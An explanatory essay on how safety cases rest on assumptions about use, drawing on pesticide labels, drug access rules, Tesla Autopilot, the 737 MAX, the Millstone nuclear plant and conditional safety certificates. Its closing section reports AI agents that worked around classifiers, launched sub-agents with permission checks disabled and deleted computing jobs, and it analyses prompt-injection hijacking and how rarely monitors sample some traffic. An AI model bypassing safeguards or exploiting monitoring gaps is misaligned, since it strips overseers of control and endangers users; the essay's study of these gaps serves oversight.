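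Some of these limits are much easier to keep than others. A farmer can measure out the agent and the herbicide in any weather, and purchase records would help an inspector check. The heat and rain limits are harder to keep because they further reduce the few hours available for spraying. The trade publication Agri-Pulse's *EPA approves over-the-top use of dicamba for two years* says that the conditions could make the products difficult for growers to use.

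EPA again concludes that the use poses no unreasonable risk "when applied according to label directions", which has the same conditional form as the conclusion that failed in court. Like the 2016 and 2018 approvals, this one is temporary, and it expires after the 2027 season. Applicators must record the details of every application. EPA plans to review compliance as well as reports of damage before deciding whether to renew the approval, which is better than assuming that applicators follow the label. The records will help only if inspectors compare them with independent evidence such as local wind measurements, since a farmer who sprayed illegally is unlikely to record it.

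The campaign groups that won in 2020 returned to the same appeals court within two weeks with National Family Farm Coalition's *Petition for Review* (2026). They argue that a central question is whether EPA complied with the earlier ruling. A 17 September press release from one of the groups, Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists* (2026), mentions the 2020 and 2024 rulings but no ruling on the new approval.

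Another release, Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump EPA Encouraged Dicamba-Maker Bayer to Recommend How Its Controversial, Drift-Prone Pesticide* (2026), contends that EPA offered Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, a choice of restrictions in 2025 and that the final restrictions closely resembled those Bayer picked. Consulting the manufacturer makes sense because it knows the chemistry. But Bayer sells the product whether or not farmers follow the label, and it doesn't bear the loss when a farmer violates the label. Farmers and contractors can better judge which limits they could keep in a windy June.

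### Medicines and the prescriber's freedom

A medicine's label restricts the people who use it much less. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular conditions, doses and patients, based on evidence that its benefits outweigh its risks in those uses. The manufacturer may not promote it for anything else. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included promoting an antidepressant for children without FDA approval for that use. A doctor, however, may lawfully prescribe the same drug to a child.

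Doctors often prescribe drugs in ways the label doesn't cover, which is called off-label prescribing. American law leaves the practice of medicine largely to doctors and the states. There is good reason for this freedom, because companies often don't test drugs in children or in people with rare diseases, who still need treatment. But it means that the evidence behind a drug's approval covers only some of the people who will take it. Professional standards and the threat of negligence claims restrain doctors whether or not a use is on the label.

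A few drugs are too dangerous for these restraints to be enough. A 2007 law lets the FDA require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, which in its strictest form restricts who can prescribe, dispense and receive the drug. The best-known example is isotretinoin, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. Doctors and pharmacies must enrol in the iPLEDGE programme before they can prescribe or dispense it. Before dispensing it to a patient who could become pregnant, the pharmacy must also obtain an authorisation, which requires a recent negative pregnancy test.

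The iPLEDGE rules are easier to enforce than a dicamba label because a pharmacist must obtain authorisation before handing over the pills. A farmer who has bought the herbicide can spray it at any hour, and someone has to catch him afterwards. Those bound by the iPLEDGE rules also have a continuing interest in staying enrolled.

But access controls apply only when the drug is dispensed. The programme can verify a pregnancy test but not that a patient uses contraception for the next month, and some patients have become pregnant while taking the drug. The programme also doesn't stop an enrolled doctor from prescribing isotretinoin off-label for a different skin disease. Doctors probably tolerate the programme because it restricts only the conduct that leads to one particular harm.

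Such a system can also fail by blocking people who have complied, so whoever makes access to a drug depend on it has to keep it working. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and pharmacies could not get through, and patients missed treatment.

### Where a car will drive itself

Carmakers can go further than drug companies because they can build a condition into the product. Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which it is designed to work. The manufacturer can describe that domain in the owner's manual and rely on the driver to stay within it, or can prevent the system from operating outside it.

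In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver was supposed to supervise it constantly. Tesla had designed the steering function for highways with controlled access, where vehicles don't cross the carriageway. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, and nothing in the car prevented the driver from using Autopilot there. In the 37 minutes it was on, the system detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

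The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, partly blamed a design that let the driver use the automation in ways Tesla's guidance warned against. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but it can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, again on a highway with ordinary junctions, and the Tesla's driver died too.

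Tesla argued that limits of this kind don't suit a system that a driver supervises, because the driver decides where it is appropriate to use it. This argument has some merit, since a driver can see roadworks that the car's map doesn't show, and a system that switches itself off unexpectedly creates its own danger. But the argument depends on the driver being attentive and knowing the limits. Drivers learn mostly from experience, and each uneventful trip on an unsuitable road makes them think that the warning in the manual doesn't matter. The warning resembles the drivers' notices on the Cambrian line, except that Tesla's customers had no employer to train them.

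California took the stricter course for vehicles that drive without a human supervisor. Under the deployment rules it adopted in 2018, a manufacturer had to identify the operational design domain in its application and certify that the vehicles were designed so that they could not drive themselves in areas outside it. This made the manufacturer, which could lose its permit, responsible for the limit, so passengers did not have to remember it.

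How well an engineered limit works depends on what the car can measure. Location is fairly easy, because the car can compare its position with a map. Weather is harder, because the car has to judge whether fog is too thick using the same sensors that the fog obstructs. The driver's attention is harder still. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California, while a game was running on the driver's phone. Tesla intended Autopilot for that type of road, so a limit on location would not have prevented the crash. A manufacturer can monitor the driver's eyes or hands, but these are only proxies for attention.

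### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety argument for the 737 MAX depended on how pilots would respond to one kind of malfunction. Airline pilots are about as well trained and closely supervised as any users could be, and their own lives are at stake. Even so, two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The MAX had a new automatic function, MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It took its readings from one of two sensors, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement, correct it with switches on the control column and, if it continued, cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Certification guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that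 pilots would respond within about four seconds.

Boeing had tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. In September 2019 the NTSB found that those tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also triggered the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and the NTSB concluded that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the manual for pilots, so the Indonesian crew had no reason to suspect it.

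A congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had found the result catastrophic. Years before the aircraft entered service, this was direct evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

No rule could have made the assumption true, because an airline's order to respond within four seconds would have done little to make its pilots faster. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider every place in the MAX safety assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response, taking into account all the alerts that pilots might face at once. It also wanted better methods for testing such assumptions in future designs.

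When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it ordered changes to the aircraft first. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The FAA also revised the emergency procedures and required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft. Regulators can check whether airlines have installed the software and pilots have done the training. Pilots still have to recognise a malfunction and respond to it, but they can now control the aircraft even if they respond slowly.

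## What happens when an assumption stops being true

A safety case that is correct when a regulator accepts it can be wrong ten years later. The surroundings may change, as when the dairy near the invented bridge bought heavier tankers. Engineers may discover that a figure they relied on was too optimistic, as with the compressor blades in the Trent 1000. Or staff may change how they work.

People usually drift from the assumptions in a safety case for ordinary reasons. They find a quicker way to do a job, nothing goes wrong, and it becomes normal. New staff learn the job from colleagues rather than from the safety case, so eventually nobody remembers doing it differently. A generous safety margin can hide the problem, because people can break an assumption many times without harm, as happened for more than sixteen years at one American nuclear plant.

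### Hot fuel at Millstone

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company ran three reactors at the Millstone station in Waterford, Connecticut. During refuelling outages at Unit 1, staff moved fuel from the reactor to the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water. Used fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, though less each day, and the pool's cooling system has to remove that heat.

The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) describes two cases from the unit's safety analysis report. In the normal case, staff would move part of the core to the pool after 150 hours of cooling in the reactor, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "abnormal" or "emergency" case, they would move the whole core after 250 hours, and the pool would also need the shutdown cooling system, which otherwise cools the reactor.

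The company assumed in its analysis that a normal move would involve a third of the core, so a whole core would give off about three times as much heat after the same wait. The length of the wait has a smaller effect. By a standard approximation, fuel that has run for two years gives off about 19 per cent more heat 150 hours after shutdown than after 250.

In ten outages between 1974 and 1991, staff began moving the whole core before 250 hours had passed. In seven of those, they began before 150 hours. In one other outage, they began a partial move before 150 hours.

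During most of these outages, the heat in the pool exceeded what its heat exchangers were designed to remove. Staff made up the difference by connecting the shutdown cooling system, and from 1980 to 1991 they did this without a written procedure. The pool never exceeded its design limit of 150°F (66°C), and the NRC found no actual harm to safety. But nobody had calculated beforehand whether the two systems could remove the heat from fuel moved so early.

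### What the company did wrong

The NRC decided that routinely moving the whole core was not itself the offence, although the analysis called such moves abnormal. The word "abnormal" could imply that the moves would be rare, but the agency could not conclude that the company had committed itself to any limit on their frequency. The company had also told NRC staff about the practice at a meeting in June 1988, and the NRC encouraged plants to remove the whole core to reduce risk during shutdowns.

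The violation was starting too early without evaluating the effect. An inspector could check 150 or 250 hours against the plant's records, but "abnormal" gave no number to check.

This is a fair reading of what the company had promised, but it leaves a gap in the safety argument. In the report, the whole-core case could depend on two cooling systems, while the normal case had to work with one. If analysts accepted the weaker arrangement because they expected to need it rarely, that low frequency was an assumption of the safety argument. A British inspector might have treated the frequency as an implicit limit, like the number of crane lifts over a storage pond.

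### From an engineer's complaint to a fine

The company had a good chance to notice the problem in 1988, when it applied to store more fuel in the pool. In the application, it analysed the same two cases and called the assumptions conservative, although most of the actual moves had put more heat into the pool than assumed. According to the NRC, nobody who prepared or reviewed the application asked whether the cases matched what staff did.

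The question finally came up in June 1992, and the company reported a problem to the NRC in October 1993. Its report described a hypothetical move starting at 150 hours and left out the seven outages in which staff had started sooner. The NRC treated the matter as minor in 1994, but later concluded that it would have taken stronger action if it had known how often the company had started early.

In August 1995 George Galatis, an engineer at the company, and the citizens' group We the People petitioned the NRC, alleging that the company had knowingly violated its licence for about 20 years (Taylor, 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*). A month earlier, the company had asked the NRC to let it move the whole core as a normal practice and to add technical specifications on refuelling. The NRC checked the design and the heat calculations and approved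 the request that November, so the company might have obtained permission years earlier if it had done the analysis and asked.

By then the inquiry had spread well beyond fuel. Unit 1 shut down in November 1995 and the other two early in 1996. The NRC would not let any of them restart until the company had corrected a wide range of differences between the plants and their licensing documents. It also ordered independent checks of that work, according to the NRC's *Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (1999).

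In December 1997 the NRC proposed fines totalling $2.1 million, the largest civil penalty it had ever proposed. A press release from the NRC (1997) lists the reasons, which include:

- 14 violations in how the company controlled and verified the design, some of them affecting the Unit 1 pool's cooling system;
- 17 involving missing or inadequate safety evaluations, or safety analysis reports that the company had not updated;
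- 17 in which the company failed to find significant problems promptly, correct them or prevent them from recurring.

The fine therefore did not cover the early fuel moves, although some of the violations it did cover concerned the same pool. In May 1999 the NRC cited the company for those moves, the missing procedure and two incomplete submissions, but imposed no fine. Most of these violations were too old for one, and the agency said it would have waived it anyway because the company had already paid the earlier fine, replaced almost all its managers and kept the reactors shut for about two years.

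The long shutdown must have cost the company far more than $2.1 million. Unit 3 restarted on 30 June 1998, according to the NRC (1999). Three weeks later the company announced that Unit 1 would never reopen.

### When a licensee may change its plant without asking

The company broke section 50.59 of the federal regulations, which since 1962 has let reactor licensees make some changes without prior approval. The current version, in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, has four steps.

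1. The licensee asks whether the proposal would change the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report, or involve a test outside what the report covers. A change counts if it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how staff control it, or the analysis showing that it will work.
2. The licensee asks whether the proposal requires a change to the technical specifications. If it does, the licensee must apply for a licence amendment.
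3. The licensee puts the proposal through eight tests. If it meets any of them, the licensee must obtain an amendment before going ahead.
4. If the proposal meets none, the licensee may proceed. It must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary, and send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months.

Four of the tests ask whether the proposal would cause more than a minimal increase in

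- the frequency of an accident already analysed;
- the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
- the consequences of an accident already analysed;
- the consequences of such a malfunction.

The other four ask whether it would

- make possible a new type of accident;
- make possible a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material;
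- depart from the method of calculation described in the report.

At a hypothetical plant, the safety report assumes that an operator closes a valve within ten minutes of an alarm. Managers want the same operator to watch a second panel, which would raise the time to fifteen minutes. They can't treat this as only a staffing matter, because the regulation counts assumed response times as part of the plant's procedures. They can probably record their reasoning and go ahead if the tank behind the valve takes forty minutes to overflow, but they have to apply for approval if it takes twelve.

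### What the technical specifications leave out

Technical specifications protect selected limits. Section 50.59 covers the much larger body of description and analysis from which the NRC and licensees select those limits. At Millstone, the NRC relied on section 50.59 and the waiting times in the safety analysis report to show that moving fuel early was a violation. The licensee may change such figures itself, but it must first work out the effect of the change.

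The test on methods of calculation covers changes to the safety analysis, which no control room instrument could detect. A licensee might replace one computer model of an accident with another that predicts lower fuel temperatures. The plant is unchanged and every limit still holds, but the calculated margin has grown, and the licensee could use it to justify running the reactor harder. The licensee therefore needs approval for the new model unless the NRC has already approved it for the intended use. If the licensee only adjusts part of the existing method, it can proceed without approval when the results are conservative or essentially the same.

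This protection depends on how detailed and accurate the plant's safety analysis report is. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) found that newer plants had more detailed reports than older ones, so section 50.59 covered more of their equipment and procedures. A plant with a vague report had more freedom to make changes. Northeast's own review had found errors and omissions in its report, and its process for updating the report would not have kept it accurate even if staff had followed every step.

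The NRC was partly to blame. A separate rule required licensees to update their reports periodically, but the agency and the industry had not applied it consistently, so some important design information was never added to the reports. One commissioner wrote that the agency had failed to implement the rule "for reasons that remain unclear to me" (Dicus (1997), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*).

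Out-of-date records may be most useful as a sign that managers aren't checking other things either. NRC staff checked refuelling practices at every American power reactor and, according to Thompson, a few plants may have refuelled inconsistently with their reports. A wider check of reports led to findings mostly of low significance. But special inspections found significant problems at Northeast's plants, where the records were poor.

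Thompson was also wary of the money and inspectors' time needed to correct them. The NRC budgeted $4.5 million a year for twelve design inspections, and he warned that verifying every commitment could take inspectors away from the plants' day-to-day safety. He doubted that most of the proposed new rules would improve safety enough to pass the NRC's test for imposing them on existing plants.

### A change that nobody proposes

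Section 50.59 also depends on someone recognising that they are making a change. An engineer who wants a new pump fills in a form, which leads to an evaluation, but refuelling staff who start a day earlier than last time may not think they are changing anything.

Lawyers and engineers call this a "de facto" change. When the NRC revised the rule in 1999, one commenter wanted it to state that it covered only "proposed" changes (NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999)). The rule would then have been harder to apply to a company in Northeast's position, and licensees would have benefited from not noticing what their staff did. The best defence is probably to compare the report with actual practice from time to time. After Millstone, the NRC told its inspectors to read the relevant parts of the report before an inspection and check whether the plant's practices matched.

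The 1999 revision tightened the rule in some ways and loosened it in another. It made clear that additions to a plant count as changes, as do changes to the analysis alone. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people confused whether a change was safe with whether it needed approval. The old test required approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased" at all. The revision allowed minimal increases without approval, as the commissioners had told their staff to do in March 1998, according to the NRC (1999). This was probably sensible, because engineers are tempted to claim that a tiny increase is zero when any increase requires approval.

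The NRC may soon loosen the rule further. In July 2026 it proposed letting licensees use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. Licensees could also change some calculation methods without NRC review if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking them (Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC's chairman hopes to have a final rule before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

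Licensees know their own models well, so this could save time without reducing safety. But it would rely more on the inspectors who check the licensees' evaluations afterwards. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its "most experienced folks".

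### Approval for every change

A regulator could avoid relying on the licensee's judgement by approving every change itself. ONR did this for the operating rules it had approved at EDF Energy's nuclear power stations, even when a change mattered little for safety.

In 2016, ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* concluded that this created unnecessary work for both sides. ONR now requires permission only for changes to the rules with the highest safety significance. It said that safety standards and the level of oversight would stay the same, and that inspectors would have more time for issues that affect safety. The announcement gave no figures for the time saved, but the finding fits the American experience with technical specifications that had grown too large. Licensees must still control and classify the changes that ONR no longer approves.

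Requiring approval for trivial changes can also discourage people from correcting a rule. If changing a badly worded limit takes months, staff may learn to work around it, so that practice no longer matches the written rule.

### When the analysis itself is in doubt

Sometimes nobody has changed anything, but new information suggests that the analysis was wrong. The US Department of Energy has a specific rule for this at its nuclear sites, which contractors mostly run. The department defines a site's safety basis as its documented safety analysis and hazard controls (DOE's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014)). Under part 830 of the federal nuclear regulations, a contractor that learns that this analysis may be inadequate must put or keep the facility in a safe condition and notify the department. It must then determine whether the problem raises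 a safety question that the department has not reviewed. It can't lift any restrictions it has imposed until it has sent the department a safety evaluation of the situation.

Suppose a storage building holds drums of radioactive waste, and its fire analysis assumes that the lids stay on up to 400 °C. A laboratory tests some spare lids and finds that two come off at 330 °C. The contractor doesn't yet know whether the spares are typical. It stops accepting drums, removes anything that could fuel a fire and tells the department the same day. A month later, it finds that the two lids came from a faulty batch that it never used on drums, submits its evaluation and resumes work.

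The Department of Energy's duty is important because it requires the contractor to act while the answer is uncertain. At Millstone, sixteen months passed between the first question about the fuel moves and the company's report to the NRC. The NRC called the company slow but found no violation in the delay, because nobody had moved a core in the meantime and the company had reported promptly once its analysis was ready. The Department of Energy's duty would have required precautions before the analysis was ready.

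A weakness of this duty is that it starts only when the contractor recognises a potential inadequacy. A contractor that would lose work by doing so can take a long time to decide whether a worrying result counts as one.

### Small changes that add up, and temporary rules that stay

Reviewing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. Under section 50.59, the licensee compares each proposed change with its report as amended by earlier changes. If ten successive changes each raised the frequency of an accident by 4 per cent, and each counted as minimal, the total increase would be 48 per cent.

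British nuclear licensees therefore also review the whole safety case, usually every ten years. In this periodic safety review, ONR expects the licensee to confirm that each operating rule still serves its purpose and that people can comply with it. The licensee also considers operating experience, new analysis and improvements in technology. But a practice like the one at Millstone could continue for years between reviews, so periodic review can only supplement day-to-day checks.

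Temporary rules are another common source of drift. A licensee may need one during an experiment or while it waits for a spare part. For example, if a cooling fan fails, the licensee might cap the plant's power at 80 per cent until a replacement arrives. ONR expects temporary rules to be consistent with the safety case, and wants managers to make sure they are reversed at the right time. Inspectors look for "temporary" rules that have been in place for years and ask why the licensee hasn't withdrawn them or made them permanent, since it may be using the label to avoid a full review. An expiry date would help, because the licensee would have to justify extending the rule.

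### Watching the assumptions directly

Most of these controls begin with an event, such as a proposed change or a review date. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed monitoring the assumptions themselves. In work published in 2015, she defined a leading indicator as a warning sign that an assumption is failing or weakening. She argued that the general figures companies often track, such as the number of minor injuries, are poor indicators of whether a major accident is becoming more likely.

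Her method lists the assumptions behind the safety analysis and attaches actions to each. Borrowing from a planning method developed at the RAND Corporation, she distinguishes shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true, from hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. She also uses signposts, which are future events that should prompt people to re-examine the assumption. Someone has to be responsible for each indicator and know what to do when it gives a warning.

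For the assumption that fuel at Millstone would cool for at least 150 hours, the list might have looked like this:

| Part of the method | Possible entry for Millstone |
|---|---|
| Shaping action | A lock on the refuelling crane that opens 150 hours after shutdown |
| Hedging action | A tested, written procedure for connecting the second cooling system |
| Signpost | Any plan to shorten outages or store more fuel in the pool |
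| Indicator | Hours between shutdown and the first fuel move, recorded at every outage |

The indicator would have cost almost nothing and would have revealed the problem in 1974. It would also have warned of a breach in advance if the wait had been shrinking from one outage to the next.

Choosing which assumptions to monitor is harder, because a large safety case contains thousands. Leveson advises choosing those that a plausible event could make false, without estimating how likely that event is, because people tend to underestimate the chance of events they haven't seen. This seems wise, but it makes the list longer. The evidence for her method comes mainly from past accidents and worked examples, not from comparisons between companies that do and don't use it.

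### A forklift that checks its own conditions

In some systems a computer can check the assumptions continuously and respond within a second. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed conditional safety certificates for this purpose. They focused on machines from different makers that connect in the field, such as a tractor and a baler, because engineers cannot test every combination in advance.

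Each machine carries a certificate that engineers wrote and checked during development. The certificate lists several safety claims, from the most useful to the most cautious, with the conditions for each. Some conditions are requirements for other machines, which those machines' certificates must meet. Others are facts the machine can check with its sensors. While it runs, the machine works out which conditions hold and operates under the most useful claim they support.

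Take an invented driverless forklift in a warehouse where people walk around. Ceiling cameras warn it when someone is about to step into its path, at least 3 metres ahead. If the forklift travels at v metres per second, the warning and the brakes take t seconds to act, and it then slows at a metres per second squared, it stops in a distance of

v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a).

At 2 metres per second on a dry floor, with t at 0.5 and a at 2, this comes to 2 metres, which is short enough. On a wet floor, a falls to 0.8 and the distance grows to 3.5 metres, which is too long. At 0.5 metres per second the forklift stops in about 0.4 metres even when the floor is wet, and its own scanner can see people 1 metre away. The engineers therefore write two claims:

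- It may travel at 2 metres per second if the cameras' certificate supports a total delay of 0.5 seconds, the floor is dry and the brakes have passed a test in the past 24 hours.
- It may travel at 0.5 metres per second if its own scanner works and the brakes have passed the same test.

If neither set of conditions holds, the forklift stops. One morning might go like this:

| Time | What changes | Speed allowed |
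|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | All conditions hold | 2 m/s |
| 10:15 | A cleaning machine wets the floor | 0.5 m/s |
| 11:00 | The floor dries | 2 m/s |
| 11:40 | A lamp fails, and in poor light the cameras' certificate supports a delay of only 1.2 seconds | 0.5 m/s |
| 12:30 | The brake test expires | Stop |

At 11:40 the forklift receives only a signal that the cameras no longer support the shorter delay, with no information about the lamp. It could have stopped in time with the shorter delay, but with a delay of 1.2 seconds it would need 3.4 metres to stop.

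The forklift can check only conditions that its engineers thought to list and its sensors can measure. If stacked boxes block a camera's view and no condition covers blocked views, the forklift will carry on at full speed. A sensor can also freeze on its last reading, as the signallers' screen did in Wales, so the certificate should treat an old reading as a failed condition. The method also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, which a forklift can do almost anywhere but an aircraft in flight cannot.

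Published uses of these certificates are mostly research demonstrations with farm machinery, vehicle convoys and drones. The demonstrations show that engineers can write the certificates and that machines can evaluate them while running. Only long service would show how often a machine keeps relying on a claim when its conditions no longer actually hold.

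## What AI safety arguments assume about deployment

The invented forklift came with a written list of the conditions behind each of its safety claims. For an AI model, readers have to assemble such a list from several documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, publish system cards that describe how they tested a new model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it assesses its models together and concludes how much danger they pose.

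The conclusions of AI safety arguments depend on the conditions in which a model is deployed as well as on the model itself. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic set out to assess its security controls and deployment safeguards alongside its models. If a safeguard is off, the conclusion has less support, even though the model is the same.

### From templates to risk reports

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the context of deployment in its definition of a safety case. For AI models, that context varies widely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes that one developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, while another keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to its servers.

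In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, worked with other researchers on a template for arguing that a model can't give serious help with cyberattacks. This kind of argument needs few promises about deployment, because a model that lacks an ability lacks it for every user. It still assumes that the testers gave the model tools as good as those an attacker would give it.

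OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The safety argument for such a model can't rest on a lack of dangerous capabilities, so it has to rest on conditions that can change after release, such as who uses the model and whether anyone monitors its use.

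Another 2024 proposal, for dynamic safety cases, addressed this problem by linking claims to measurements taken in operation, so that a change in the measurements would prompt a review of the claims. Anthropic's risk reports are instead due every three to six months. In a pilot for these reports, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) limited their conclusion to a specific period, finding that the risk from models acting on their own against their developers' intentions was very low "as of Summer 2025".

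### Who has access, and whether the safeguards are on

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes two configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use, with safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. The two have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, so the difference in safety comes entirely from the safeguards and from who has access. The safety argument for Fable 5 assumes that blocking classifiers are running. These programs read requests and answers and stop the dangerous ones. The argument for Mythos 5 relies more on who the users are.

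In 2024, Anthropic planned to treat vetting a partner as a "compensating control" when the partner needed weaker safeguards. The plan is in its policy change log (Anthropic, 2026). This arrangement works as long as either the vetting or the usual safeguards are in place.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors had no screening process that would have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

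A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flags could have noticed the gap. The signallers' screen in Wales failed similarly, when one fault removed both the speed restrictions and the means of seeing that they were missing.

Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, which is fairly reassuring. Anthropic also argues that the conversations were mostly short, and that real help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. But the figures imply an average of about 2,700 exchanges per person, so short conversations do not rule out prolonged use.

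The February report missed all this because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had published a rating of very low for the risk its models posed at that time, and now rates it as low. The safety argument depended on the classifiers running wherever they were needed, but nobody had listed every place where people could reach a model, just as no document had mentioned the propped-open door.

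Access controls can also fail for individual users. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

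### Tools, permissions and use inside the company

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or browsing the web. The damage it can do depends on its permissions, which customers largely set for their own agents.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging for similar coding work, but it applies to a customer's agent only if the customer gives it comparable jobs and permissions. OpenAI also tested browsing and office settings, so the results cover more of the ways customers might use the model, though not all of them.

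Memory is a less obvious permission. If agents keep information between tasks or read one another's work, misaligned behaviour that starts in one could spread to others after the developer has finished testing. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes this risk in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. It found that Anthropic was the only AI company to have explicitly discussed the risk for a particular deployment, in its Mythos report.

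Attackers can also try to take over an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Anthropic considers an agent that has broad internet access and is exempt from the classifiers, and rates it as extremely unlikely that an attacker could get serious help with a biological weapon this way. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic argues partly that if hijacking such agents worked reliably, people would already be doing it to get free computing for ordinary work, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has succeeded at scale. But an attacker who needs only a few hijacked agents faces an easier problem than one who wants a steady supply.

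Inside the company, the developer is supposed to set the permissions itself. One Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other computing jobs. Anthropic was monitoring neither the employee's use nor the agents, so it learned of the problem from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

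Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

The system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, gives a measured rate for similar behaviour. Anthropic found that the model worked around classifiers or faulty permission checks in rare cases, and launched agents with the checks disabled in very rare cases. Together these made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. Ten million completions could still include almost 1,000 such cases. The rate also excludes unmonitored use, which is where the jobs were deleted.

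### How much traffic anyone checks

Anthropic's argument about misaligned models relies heavily on detection. A model trying to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's internal systems would probably need many attempts, many of which would occur where monitors operate, and the monitors would probably catch at least one.

How well this works depends on the share of traffic that the monitors read. ai.rud.is lists the shares from the August report. The last column below, calculated for this comparison, gives the chance that a monitor reads at least one of 100 suspicious items if it picks each item independently at random.

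| Internal traffic | Share read | Chance of reading at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All | Certain |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 99% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | Practically certain |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% |

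In terms of coverage, the claim that repeated attempts would be detected is strong for the first three kinds of traffic. On the fourth, a model would have to make about 350 attempts before the monitor had an even chance of reading one. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in this fourth kind of traffic. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the monitor samples each attempt independently. If it samples whole sessions and all 100 attempts fall within a single session, the chance of reading any of them drops back to 0.2 per cent.

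A dangerous item can be missed even after it is read. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers. Early in 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique of the August document, thezvi doubts that the dangerous kind of misalignment would look different enough from the everyday kind that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

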